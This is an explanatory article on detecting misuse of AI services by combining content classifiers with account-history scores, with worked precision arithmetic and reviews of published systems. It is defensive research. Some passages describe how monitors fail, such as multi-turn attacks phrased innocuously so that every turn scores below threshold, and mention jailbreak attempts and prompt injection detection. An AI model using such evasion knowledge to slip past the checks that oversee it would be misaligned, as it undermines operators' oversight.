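# Combining content classifiers and user-context classifiers to detect harmful activity

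## What each classifier sees, and why precision at high recall is the test

Online platforms and AI services use automated classifiers to find harmful activity, such as fraud, spam, hacking or requests for help with weapons. A classifier takes in information and returns a score. The operator acts on scores above a chosen threshold, perhaps by blocking a reply, sending the case to a human reviewer or closing the account. A *content classifier* scores a request, reply, post or conversation for harm based on what it contains. A *user-context classifier* scores an account based on information beyond that content, such as the account's age, history, behaviour and links to other accounts. An *ensemble* combines two or more such scores into one decision, and is worth using only if it does better than its strongest member alone.

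Suppose someone asks an AI model how to list every machine and open port on a range of network addresses. Administrators routinely do this on their own networks, and intruders do it before a break-in. The request might come from a security firm that has had its account for six years, or from a day-old account that already has two flags for malware requests. The text is the same in both cases, so any content classifier gives both requests the same score.

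This is common in computer security. Before building a misuse monitor, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) sorted hacking techniques in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They counted writing patches as always harmless, deploying a worm as always harmful, and scanning a network as harmful only when the purpose was malicious. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as another request that fits either purpose. In its safeguards for the model Fable 5, Anthropic attributes the difference to "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and expects to block such high-risk requests until it can better limit access to known good actors. An operator without good information about the account has to either refuse legitimate security firms or help intruders.

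Some operators already respond to the same prompt differently depending on the account. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for a working exploit of a published vulnerability. A default account gets a warning or a refusal, while a vetted account gets the code. The example doesn't include error rates, and vetting is a much coarser signal than a score based on an account's behaviour.

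### Six inputs

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists six inputs that may help detect misuse of an AI model. The table sorts them by the definitions above and adds what each might contribute to the network-scan case.

| Input | Kind | In the network-scan case |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | Content | The wording of the request |
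| The model's initial response, possibly hidden from the user | Content | Whether the reply contains a working command |
| Earlier turns of the same interaction | Content, if the conversation is the item | A remark that the network belongs to a former employer |
| The user's past interactions with AI models | Context | Two flagged malware requests |
| Other users' past interactions | Context | Thirty new accounts asking about the same addresses |
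| Background information about the user | Context | A verified company identity |

The line between content and context is slightly blurred, because past interactions are also text, and an operator may well run a content classifier over them. The resulting number of flags is still context for the current request, because the request doesn't contain it.

Shah and colleagues give reasons for using fewer than six inputs: some techniques cannot take them all, more input can cost more, and background checks raise privacy concerns and add friction for ordinary users. They also recommend combining small probes on a model's internal activations, specially trained classifier models, prompted general language models, and human labelling, mainly because these have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes", so one may catch what another misses. Combining them can also reduce costs, since a small model can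 screen everything and pass the uncertain cases to a larger one. They add that current research has not quantified the benefit.

Their argument is about techniques, and it applies only partly to inputs. Two techniques applied to the same ambiguous prompt can easily fail together, because neither has the missing fact. A user-context classifier starts from different information, which is a better reason to expect different mistakes. That justifies running the test, but the result is still needed to show whether the mistakes differ.

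### Message, conversation or account

A content score usually applies to a message or a conversation, and a user-context score to an account. Both scores have to refer to the same unit before combining them is possible.

The choice of unit, message or user, changes how rare the target is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. By these estimates, the signs are five to seven times rarer per message than per weekly user.

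The unit a classifier judges also changes which cases count as harmful. Alfano and colleagues divided long sessions with an AI agent into chunks and labelled each one, so a refusal in the middle of an attack counted as harmless. The same type of monitor was better at locating harm when trained on chunk labels, and better at ranking sessions when trained on whole-session labels. Some harm can't be located in any single interaction. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give the example of a user who asks Anthropic's Claude to click a button on a website, which might be a test of the page or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Operators commonly combine flags on single interactions into a violation rate for each user, but that rate is zero if no single click is flagged.

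The operator can combine the scores at the level of the request or the account. For requests, the operator attaches the account's current score to each new request and estimates whether that request is harmful given who sent it. For accounts, the operator summarizes the content scores, for instance as the highest score or the share of requests over a threshold, and combines that summary with the account score to estimate whether the account is harmful. The choice should depend on the action the operator is considering. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes both request-level actions, in which classifiers steer or stop a reply in real time, and account-level actions, in which patterns of violations lead to warnings or bans. Information from earlier conversations can also be passed to the request level as text. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive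 conversations* (2026) describes short notes on safety-relevant facts from those conversations, which the model can use when a later request would look ordinary without them.

Using request scores to judge whole accounts can turn a low false-positive rate into a high one. Suppose a content classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and an innocent customer sends 200 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87%. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of harmless sessions flagged, as well as the share of harmless chunks, because one false flag can interrupt a whole session. Mistakes about accounts are more serious still. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic counted 398,000 appeals against bans and overturned 42,000 bans on appeal. Not everyone appeals, so those figures don't give the share of bans that were wrong,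 but they show that wrongful bans number in the tens of thousands.

### The measures, and what rarity does to them

Once the unit is fixed, five measures describe a classifier and the traffic it works on:

- *Recall* is the share of truly harmful cases that the system flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the system flags.
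- *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are truly harmful.
- *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one.

Recall depends only on harmful cases and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones, so neither changes with how common harm is. Precision depends on both groups, so it falls as harm becomes rarer.

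If 0.1% of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, there are 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 harmless ones. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 900 of the harmful requests and 9,990 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 900 out of 10,890, or 8.3%, which means about eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms.

The same arithmetic in terms of odds shows what would have to change:

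$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}} \times \frac{\text{prevalence}}{1-\text{prevalence}}$$

In the example, recall divided by the false-positive rate is 90, so a flag is 90 times more common among harmful requests than among harmless ones. The odds that a request is harmful start at 1 to 999, and a flag multiplies them by 90, which raises them only to about 1 to 11. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) sets out this identity for surveillance systems and calls the mistake of looking only at the ratio the prosecutor's fallacy.

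Here is the precision at 90% recall for several false-positive rates and prevalences:

| False-positive rate | 8% harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 89% | 48% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The top left cell is an example from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict that an AI agent's steps will end in misconduct. *PreAct-Bench* uses 8% as a rough figure for the share of malicious queries to deployed language models. Serious harms are often much rarer, as OpenAI's estimates for mental-health emergencies suggest, and for those the relevant figures are on the right-hand side of the table or beyond it. On that side, raising precision from 8.3% to 47% at the same recall means removing nine in ten false alarms.

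*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect faulty citations, reports a precision of only 4.0% for GPT-5.1 when 2% of entries are bad. It also notes that the tools' ranking by precision stays the same at any prevalence, because it depends on the ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate. So an ensemble that has higher precision than the best single classifier at 90% recall on a test set rich in harmful cases should also have higher precision on live traffic, as long as harmful and harmless cases score there as they did in the test. The absolute precision has to be recalculated at the real prevalence.

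### Why a high AUC is not enough

A review team using the classifier in the worked example would spend eleven-twelfths of its time on innocent people, even though the classifier would have a very high AUC. Its 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to an AUC of about 0.995 if the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width.

AUC gives this impression because it averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, no operator can accept a false-positive rate of 20%, or even 2%, so nearly all of the average comes from settings that nobody would use. A classifier can gain AUC at those settings while its recall falls at the usable ones. Alfano and colleagues report an example from a test with 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless single requests about security. Their own monitor had the highest AUC, at 0.962, compared with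 0.953 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model used as a classifier. When they counted only false-positive rates below 10%, DeepSeek led by 0.893 to 0.867 (on a scale where 0.5 is chance).

The gap looks wider at the strictest published thresholds, where the monitor caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2.00% of harmless ones, while DeepSeek caught 52.7% and flagged 0.13%. If 0.1% of requests were harmful, precision would be about 3% for the monitor and a little under 30% for DeepSeek. The estimate for DeepSeek could be far off, because its 0.13% is a single request out of 750. DeepSeek's higher precision also comes with lower recall. Neither classifier reached 90% recall at either published threshold, so an operator who needs 90% cannot use these results to choose between them.

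Reporting habits make the problem worse. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) finds that major validation studies of pretrial risk scores, which courts use to assess defendants, typically report AUC and rarely report precision at the threshold in use. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for plotting precision against recall when one class is rare. Changing the plot doesn't always change which classifier looks better. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* proves that if one classifier's curve lies above another's everywhere in one kind of plot, it also does in the other. When the curves cross, which classifier is better depends on the recall.

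On the evenly split data in *PreAct-Bench*, the model Gemma3-27B scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on F1, a single number that averages precision and recall (0.839 against 0.815). But with the prevalence set to 8%, Gemma3-27B had a recall of 86% and a precision of 35%, while GPT-5.4 had a recall of 69% and a precision of 100%. Neither model was better on both measures. To compare them, someone would have to adjust the thresholds until both models had the same recall, then compare their precision. This measure is called *precision at fixed recall*, and the operator has to choose the recall based on how bad it is to miss a case.

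The choice of recall matters even more for ensembles of content and context classifiers, because the requests that account information could help sort are the ones a content classifier flags only when its threshold is low. In the earlier example of a million requests, suppose (the figures are invented) that 700 of the 1,000 harmful ones are blatant, and that the content classifier flags them along with 300 harmless requests. Precision and recall are then both 70%. The other 300 harmful requests look exactly like 20,000 harmless ones, such as questions about network scans. To reach 90% recall, the operator must catch 200 of these 300 disguised requests. Because the content classifier can't distinguish them from the harmless ones, the operator has to flag two-thirds of the whole ambiguous pool, which adds 13,333 false alarms and lowers precision to 6%.

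If an account score picks out 200 of the 300 disguised requests while flagging only 2,000 of the 20,000 harmless ones, adding it to the content classifier raises precision at 90% recall from 6% to 28%. At 70% recall the ensemble gains nothing, because the blatant requests were enough to reach that level. AUC rises from 0.9968 to 0.9985, which most readers of a results table would take for noise.

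## Building a score for the account

An operator can build an account score from the content classifier's earlier results for the account, facts such as the account's age and activity, its links to other accounts, or a record of what an AI model has already produced for it. In each case, the account score used with a new request should exclude that request. Otherwise, the operator counts the same evidence twice when combining the account score with the content score.

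### Adding up earlier flags

Past content scores are the cheapest material, because the classifier has already done the work. Suppose an account has had $n$ conversations with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ between 0 and 1, and the operator flags every conversation that scores at least $\tau$. Several simple rules turn this history into one number:

- The *maximum* is the highest score, $\max_i s_i$.
- The *count* is the number of flagged conversations.
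- The *rate* is the count divided by $n$.
- The *decayed sum* is $\sum_i s_i\,2^{-a_i/h}$, where $a_i$ is the age of conversation $i$ in days. A conversation loses half its weight every $h$ days.

A plain mean of an account's conversation scores hides rare events. For example, an account with 50 harmless conversations that score 0.02 each and one request for working malware that scores 0.97 has a mean of $(50 \times 0.02 + 0.97)/51 = 0.039$. An account used to write ordinary networking code, with 51 conversations that each score 0.05, has a higher mean. The maximum ranks the first account higher, at 0.97 compared with 0.05.

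The table adds two more invented accounts and sets the flagging threshold at 0.9.

| Account | Truth | Maximum | Mean | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One malware request among 50 harmless conversations | Harmful | 0.97 | 0.039 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 51 conversations about networking code | Harmless | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000 conversations, ten of them false alarms | Harmless | 0.98 | 0.025 | 10 | 0.5% |
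| 20 conversations that each score 0.40 | Harmful | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0 | 0% |

None of these rules ranks both harmful accounts above both harmless ones.

The maximum fails on the heavy user in the third row because each request adds another chance of a false flag, as with the earlier customer who sent 200. If the operator wants to flag at most 1% of innocent accounts and the errors are independent, the false-positive rate per request must be about 0.1% for a customer with ten requests and about 0.005% for one with 200. A single threshold on the maximum can't give both rates, so the threshold has to depend on the number of requests.

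A count has the same problem with volume. Dividing by $n$ removes it but makes new accounts' scores erratic, since one flag in one conversation is a rate of 100%. A common fix is to start every account with an imaginary history, such as one flag in 100 conversations. The account with one flag in one conversation then has a rate of 2/101, or 2%, while an account with ten flags in 20 conversations has 11/120, or 9%. *User-Aware Multilingual Abusive Content Detection in Social Media* (2024) uses a similar score, called user polarity, without the imaginary history. It subtracts the number of a user's abusive comments from the number of non-abusive ones and divides by the total, so a user with three comments, all non-abusive, gets the same perfect score as a user with 3,000.

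The decayed sum gives old flags less weight, which is fairer to people who did something foolish a year ago but also helps abusers who space out their activity. The sum still grows with the account's volume of activity. With a half-life of 30 days, an innocent customer who gets one false flag every ten days ends up with a steady total of about 4.4, close to that of someone who got five correct flags last week.

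The same choice comes up inside a single long prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that score each token (a word or piece of a word) and combine the scores into one for the whole prompt. One design replaces a weighted average with a maximum, so that the rest of a long text doesn't average out a short harmful passage. Another averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The counterpart for an account would be its highest weekly average, which a single false alarm in a busy week would barely affect. This is only an analogy, since the paper's tests concerned prompts.

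An operator can use several rules at once. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2024), a study that predicts which Reddit users leave after a ban on their communities, takes ten toxicity and sentiment scores for every comment, then gives the prediction model the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each score, or 40 inputs per user. Using several rules is probably the better default when there are enough labelled accounts to learn from.

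### When no single item is serious

The fourth account in the table never crosses the threshold, so the count and rate are zero and the maximum is unremarkable. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formally defines this failure for a single conversation. The conversation as a whole is harmful, every turn scores below the threshold on its own, and a scorer with access to the earlier turns could have detected the harm.

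They also found that a test of an aggregation rule can mislead when conversation length reveals the label. In CoSafe, an existing set of 1,800 conversations, every positive example had three user turns and every negative one had a single turn, so counting turns gives an AUC of 1.0. Similarly, if the abusive accounts in the test data are busier than the others, an account score can do well just by measuring activity.

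Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proposes a formula that raises the score when mild suspicion persists. It also works within one conversation, and it starts from a short proof about weighted averages. If every turn has the same score $s$, then for any weights $w_i$

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s}{\sum_i w_i} = s,$$

so twenty suspicious turns in a row score no higher than one. More generally, an average can't exceed a threshold that every single turn stays below. Corll's alternative starts from the highest turn and adds to it:

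$$\text{score} = \min\!\left(1,\; \max_i s_i + 0.45\,\frac{m}{n} + 0.15\,(c-1) + b\right)$$

Here $m$ of the $n$ turns match at least one suspicious text pattern, and $c$ is the number of different pattern categories that appear. If no category appears, the category term is zero. The bonus $b$ adds 0.2 when scores rise over at least three turns and 0.7 when the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The system blocks conversations that score 0.7 or more. A conversation of four turns that each score 0.5, all in the same category, scores $0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95$, while its weighted average is 0.5. A conversation in which only the last of four turns matches, at 0.3, scores 0.41 and is not blocked.

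On 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones, the formula had a recall of 90.8% at a false-positive rate of 1.20%. Precision was 81.5% with attacks making up 5.5% of the test conversations. If attacks made up only 0.1%, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 7%.

The recall figure also depends heavily on how Corll built the attacks. Nearly all of them are synthetic conversations assembled from sentences in a collection of adversarial prompts. When Corll raised the persistence weight from 0.375 to 0.400 during tuning, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a group of attacks that scored exactly 0.3 on every turn all reached 0.7 at once. Scores from real abuse wouldn't be so uniform. On two other collections, where attackers used innocuous language throughout, recall was zero. The text patterns matched nothing, so every turn scored zero and no aggregation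 rule could have detected the attacks.

An operator could apply the same formula to an account's conversations, although Corll didn't test that. Content classifiers rarely return exactly zero, so a conversation would need some minimum score, say 0.3, to count as a match. With that change, and without the category and bonus terms, the fourth account in the table rises from 0.40 to 0.85. The innocent heavy user stays at 0.98, because the formula never returns less than the highest conversation score.

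### Microsoft's two scores

Microsoft describes one such deployed system, the abuse monitoring for its Azure OpenAI service. Content classifiers assign harm categories and severity levels to prompts and replies. A second component scores the customer's pattern of use, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the behaviour looks intentional, and how it's changing. Repeated attempts to get around a model's restrictions, known as jailbreaks, count as a sign of intent. If the pattern looks abusive, an AI model may review a sample of the traffic, and an employee may look at cases the model can't settle with enough confidence.

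The "customer" here is usually a company with an application built on Azure, and the requests of all its users contribute to one pattern. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) explains a separate tool for individual users. The tool scores each user with a weighted combination of all the harm labels on their requests, whether those labels came from small classifiers or prompted language models. It then reports either everyone above a threshold or the top $N$ users. The top-$N$ list always includes $N$ users, even if nobody did anything wrong. Microsoft advises customers to check the scores against other signals before suspending anyone. It doesn't publish the weights or the error rates of these scores, so there is no way to tell how much a user's history adds to the content filter.

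That advice makes sense, because a score built from earlier flags includes the content classifier's mistakes. At the earlier false-positive rate of 1% per request, an innocent customer with 200 requests has about two flags if the errors are spread evenly across customers, so an account with 50 stands out. Suppose instead that the errors all fall on the 2% of innocent customers who teach security courses, and that half of their requests are wrongly flagged. The overall rate is still 1%, but each teacher has about 100 flags in 200 requests, and a longer history makes the mistake look more certain.

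The content classifier's misses carry over too, so someone whose harmful requests it never flags has a clean record, however long that record gets. Earlier flags still help when a person disguises today's request but was careless last week, as with the two malware requests in the network-scan example. Beyond that, the history mostly repeats the classifier's output, which limits the gain from combining the two.

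### Age and activity

Account age, request rates and payment records come from the operator's logs, so their errors have different causes from a content classifier's errors. These records can distinguish two accounts whose text looks identical. The usual method is to train a model, such as a set of decision trees, on accounts that reviewers have labelled as harmful or harmless, so that it predicts the label from these records.

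Such facts tend to be weak evidence on their own. Suppose that 1% of all accounts are abusive, and that 40% of abusive accounts are less than a week old, compared with 2% of harmless ones (again, invented figures). Being new is then 20 times as common among abusive accounts, but only 17% of new accounts are abusive. A rule based on age alone would punish about five innocent newcomers for every abuser. It would also miss abusers who steal old accounts.

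In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Mathur, Liu and colleagues describe a Google system for video platforms that spots automated publishing by measuring a channel's average upload pace and the time to its first upload. For hijacked accounts, a change from the account's past activity is a better sign than any absolute level of activity.

Meta combines many such facts to find hijacked advertising accounts. In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*, Palma, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent tools to look up the age of the advertised web domain, payment patterns, the timing of new connections to the account, and whether the person creating the ads behaves as they did before. The agent labels each kind of evidence benign, inconclusive or suspicious, and also gives its own verdict. Palma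 and colleagues then tried replacing that verdict with rules learned from labelled accounts, using the same evidence.

On 397 hard cases, the agent alone had 25.0% precision and 92.0% recall, while the learned rules had 44.6% precision and 66.0% recall. The rules removed 97 of the agent's 138 false alarms but missed 13 hijacked accounts that the agent had caught. Because recall fell so far, these figures don't show which method would be more precise at 90% recall. The rules scored 0.435 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts match the truth, and the agent scored 0.295, a statistically significant difference. A standard random forest scored 0.386, and the rules' lead over it could be due to chance.

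Every method's most common error was mistaking advertisers who broke the rules themselves for victims of hijacking. Both kinds of account look suspicious, but the operator needs to penalize the rule-breakers and help the victims recover their accounts. An account score therefore needs labels for the specific harm the operator wants to act on, rather than a broad label like "suspicious".

### Links to other accounts

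*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) is the best-documented test of how well a classifier can work using only facts about the account itself, although it's now five years old. It describes a system that Facebook had by then run for more than two years. Xu and colleagues trained a baseline model on about 100 facts about each account's own behaviour, such as its number of friends. When tested on accounts that had already passed the checks at registration and login, the baseline had an AUC of 0.81 and couldn't reach 95% precision at any recall.

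Their own system instead uses facts about an account's neighbours, which include friends, groups, photos, devices and internet addresses. For each type of neighbour, it summarizes simple facts, using the mean, variance and percentiles for numbers and the share of the most common value for categories. One feature might be the average age of the accounts that share a device with this one. The system goes two steps out, so it includes friends of friends, and it samples at most 50 neighbours for each feature to limit computation. This produces more than 20,000 features per account.

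Xu and colleagues deliberately left out facts about the account itself. In an early spam model, whether someone had posted a link became the dominant feature, and the model flagged almost everybody who posted links. They also removed the owner's age, sex and country, partly because attackers often give fake accounts a young age, so a model that used age could penalize real young people. Anyone who learns which inputs an account score uses can try to manipulate them, but this is harder when the inputs depend on other people's behaviour.

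Learning from 20,000 features takes more labelled accounts than human reviewers can provide, so the training has two stages:

1. A neural network learns from tens of millions of accounts with approximate labels, which come from user reports, simple rules and known waves of attacks. In spot checks, 90% to 95% of these labels were right. The network learns to recognize fake, hijacked, spamming and scamming accounts at the same time, and its last hidden layer condenses the 20,000 features into 32 numbers.
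2. A small set of decision trees takes those 32 numbers and learns from 240,000 accounts that people have reviewed, half of them abusive.

| Model | AUC | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 facts on the account's own behaviour | 0.81 | Never reached 95% precision |
| Neighbour features, first stage only | 0.89 | 22% |
| Neighbour features, both stages | 0.90 | 50% |

The second stage added only 0.01 to the AUC but more than doubled the recall at high precision, so a team that looked only at AUC might well have dropped it. The neighbour features may not account for all of the gain from the first row to the second, because the baseline learned from human labels and the neural network learned from the much larger set of approximate labels.

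Half the accounts in the test set were abusive, which inflates the precision. A recall of 50% at 95% precision on that set means that the system flagged 2.6% of harmless accounts. Xu and colleagues estimate that 5.2% of active accounts on Facebook would have been abusive without the system, and at that prevalence the same threshold would give a precision of only about 51%. Facebook presumably used a stricter threshold, because precision in live use stayed above 97% throughout the reported month. The share of abusive accounts fell to 3.8%, which means the system caught about 27% of those that the other defences had missed.

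Link features provide little information about an account with few links, as new accounts usually have. They can also cast suspicion on people because of who they are connected to. Xu and colleagues argue that one bad connection isn't enough to get someone wrongly flagged, and they let people appeal.

The Google system that Mathur and colleagues describe targets groups of linked channels. One classifier groups channels that probably have the same operator, based on signals about their infrastructure and timing. Another scores the channels' videos for signs of mass-produced synthetic spam. When both classifiers flag a group, a language model rates its channels, and human reviewers handle the uncertain cases. Requiring a group is meant to protect individual creators who are just experimenting with AI tools.

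Mathur and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned. For automatic removals, the content component alone had 95% precision on two kinds of synthetic material, and recall of 83% on one and 68% on the other. They do not compare the whole system with either classifier by itself, so the value of adding the links is unknown. Even with that comparison, the effects of content and context would be hard to separate, because the "content" component includes upload-pace features.

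### What the account has obtained

A flag records that one conversation looked bad. Some harmful projects never produce such a conversation, because each part has an innocent use and only the collection is dangerous. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes keeping an inventory of the parts.

Experts first write down what a given kind of attack requires. For phishing, which uses fake messages to steal passwords, the list might include a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads only the AI system's replies and marks which items on the list they supplied. This gives a row of ones and zeros, $v_j$, for session $j$. The account's inventory combines the rows with a logical OR:

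$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_k$$

An item is in the inventory if any session supplied it, and repeats don't count. The system flags the account when the inventory covers a chosen share of the items for any one attack. A reviewer then sees which items the account has and which are missing, and this is easier to check than a numerical score such as 0.83.

Isak and Dressman compared this detector with two others on 336 scenarios. One evaluated each session separately. The other selected the 20 messages from the whole history that most resembled known attack components and evaluated them together. All three used the same language model.

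| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Top 20 messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Inventory (Magnet) | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

(Magnet's precision here is calculated from its recall and F1.) The three precisions are close, so the recalls can be compared almost directly. Looking across sessions raised recall by about 30 percentage points. The inventory's recall is three points higher than the top-20 method's. That is about five attacks if half of the scenarios were attacks, and the difference could easily be chance.

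A second test gives the inventory somewhat more support. Isak and Dressman repeated one session's messages many times within the history, which can crowd other evidence out of a top-20 list. With 25 copies, the top-20 detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, and Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But the pattern was uneven, and with 15 copies the top-20 detector had higher recall than Magnet, 71% to 62%.

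An inventory that keeps every item forever is, like the maximum, more likely to flag innocent accounts that are heavily used. Suppose an attack has five components, the operator flags accounts with three, and the language model wrongly marks each component in one session out of 1,000. If those errors are independent, about 0.1% of innocent accounts reach three components after 50 sessions, and 74% do after 1,000. Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless sessions changed the results little, but an operator would still want to check how the inventory performs on accounts with years of use, and perhaps let old items expire.

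The harmless cases in their test were ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. Neither group includes many people like a security trainer who builds a complete mock phishing kit for a client, and whose inventory would match a criminal's. The attacks covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and an incendiary device. The detector can find only attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts.

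The test also assumed that each attacker used a single account and did not try to avoid detection. Isak and Dressman suggest looking for identifiers that are harder to acquire in bulk than user names, such as payment methods and device fingerprints. The inventory would then cover a group of linked accounts, and its accuracy would depend on whether the links were correct.

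## Combining two scores by a fixed rule

A fixed rule combines the content score and the account score using a formula the operator chooses in advance. It needs no training examples with both scores, so it suits a team with few confirmed cases of harm. But most fixed rules need a given value to mean the same thing in both scores, which is seldom true of raw scores.

### Putting both scores on one scale

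Suppose a content classifier gives a request a score of 0.97, and the account has a decayed sum of flags of 4.4. Their average, 2.7, has no meaning. Averaging can also fail when both scores run from 0 to 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard model (a model trained to label content as safe or harmful) that reasons in writing before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. If an operator averages such a score with an account score that rarely exceeds 0.05, the account score can only reorder cases within each of the guard's two groups.

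Guard models are generally overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error of nine of them on 12 datasets. This measure groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. The best model for prompts had an average error of 14.4%, and the best for replies had 11.4%. Newer models are not clearly better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, found average errors between 8.75% and 25.77% for 13 guards. The error of one of them, Qwen3Guard 8B, ranged from 3% to 27% depending on the dataset.

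Calibration repairs this by mapping each raw score to a probability, so that cases scored at 20% turn out harmful about 20% of the time. The simplest common method is logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Here $s$ is the raw score, and the operator chooses $a$ and $b$ to make the labels in a calibration set as likely as possible. If $s$ is already a probability, operators usually convert it to log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, before fitting, as *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks* (2018) explains. Temperature scaling, a simpler version, divides the log-odds by one constant. These methods work with little data because they have only one or two constants to fit, but they fit badly when the true relation isn't S-shaped.

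Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the calibration cases by score and treats each case as its own group, with a value of 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Wherever a group has a higher value than the next one, the method merges the two and gives every case in the merged group the average of their labels. For six cases with the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth merge, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), isotonic regression did better than logistic scaling in 18 of 20 conditions and had 22% lower calibration error on average. But it can overfit small samples. In the six-case example, it gives the highest scores a probability of 1 based on only two harmful cases, which is too little evidence for certainty. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability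 of Default Modelling* (2017) recommends it only when there is enough data to avoid overfitting.

For rare harms, there usually isn't enough data for isotonic regression. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful ones, so logistic scaling is probably the safer default. With either method, the calibration cases must be separate from those used to train the classifier. A classifier may separate its training cases perfectly, and isotonic regression fitted to those cases would then return only zeros and ones.

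Logistic and temperature scaling don't change the order of the cases (as long as $a$ is positive), so they can't improve a single classifier's precision at fixed recall. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a detector of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads) gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of 1.1%. Temperature scaling made those probabilities less extreme, but none of the missed attacks crossed the 50% threshold. Calibration matters in an ensemble because it changes how much each score counts relative to the other.

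### Likelihood ratios and the best possible rule

A calibrated probability still depends on how common harm was in the calibration data, which teams often enrich with harmful examples. The *likelihood ratio* removes that dependence. It is the number of times more common a score is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. If a share $\pi$ of the calibration cases were harmful, then

$$L = \frac{p}{1-p} \Big/ \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

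A score calibrated to 98% on data that were half harmful has a likelihood ratio of 49. If 0.1% of cases are harmful, the same score gives odds of harm of 49 to 999, or a probability of 4.7%. Likelihood ratios are comparable between classifiers, which is why *Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019) converts the scores of different eye-recognition systems to log-likelihood ratios before adding them. In an ensemble that judges requests, the likelihood ratio for an account score has to compare how likely that score is among harmful requests and among harmless ones, even though the score describes an account.

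With two scores, the relevant quantity is the joint likelihood ratio, which compares how common a pair of scores is in the two classes:

$$L(s_c, s_u) = \frac{P(s_c, s_u \mid \text{harmful})}{P(s_c, s_u \mid \text{harmless})}$$

According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933), ranking cases by this ratio gives the highest recall possible at any limit on the false-positive rate, among all rules based on the same scores. *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, by Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, uses the lemma to prove the same result for classifiers that only answer yes or no. At a given prevalence, ranking by this ratio also gives the highest possible precision at every level of recall.

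The difficulty is estimating the joint ratio. If an operator divides each score into 20 bands, there are 400 pairs of bands, and 200 confirmed harmful cases would leave most pairs empty. The problem becomes much smaller if the scores are independent within each class, so that among harmful cases a high content score doesn't make a high account score more likely, and the same holds among harmless cases. Each joint probability is then a product of two separate ones, and the ratio splits:

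$$\ln L(s_c, s_u) = \ln L_c + \ln L_u$$

The operator now needs 20 ratios for each score and can estimate them on different data.

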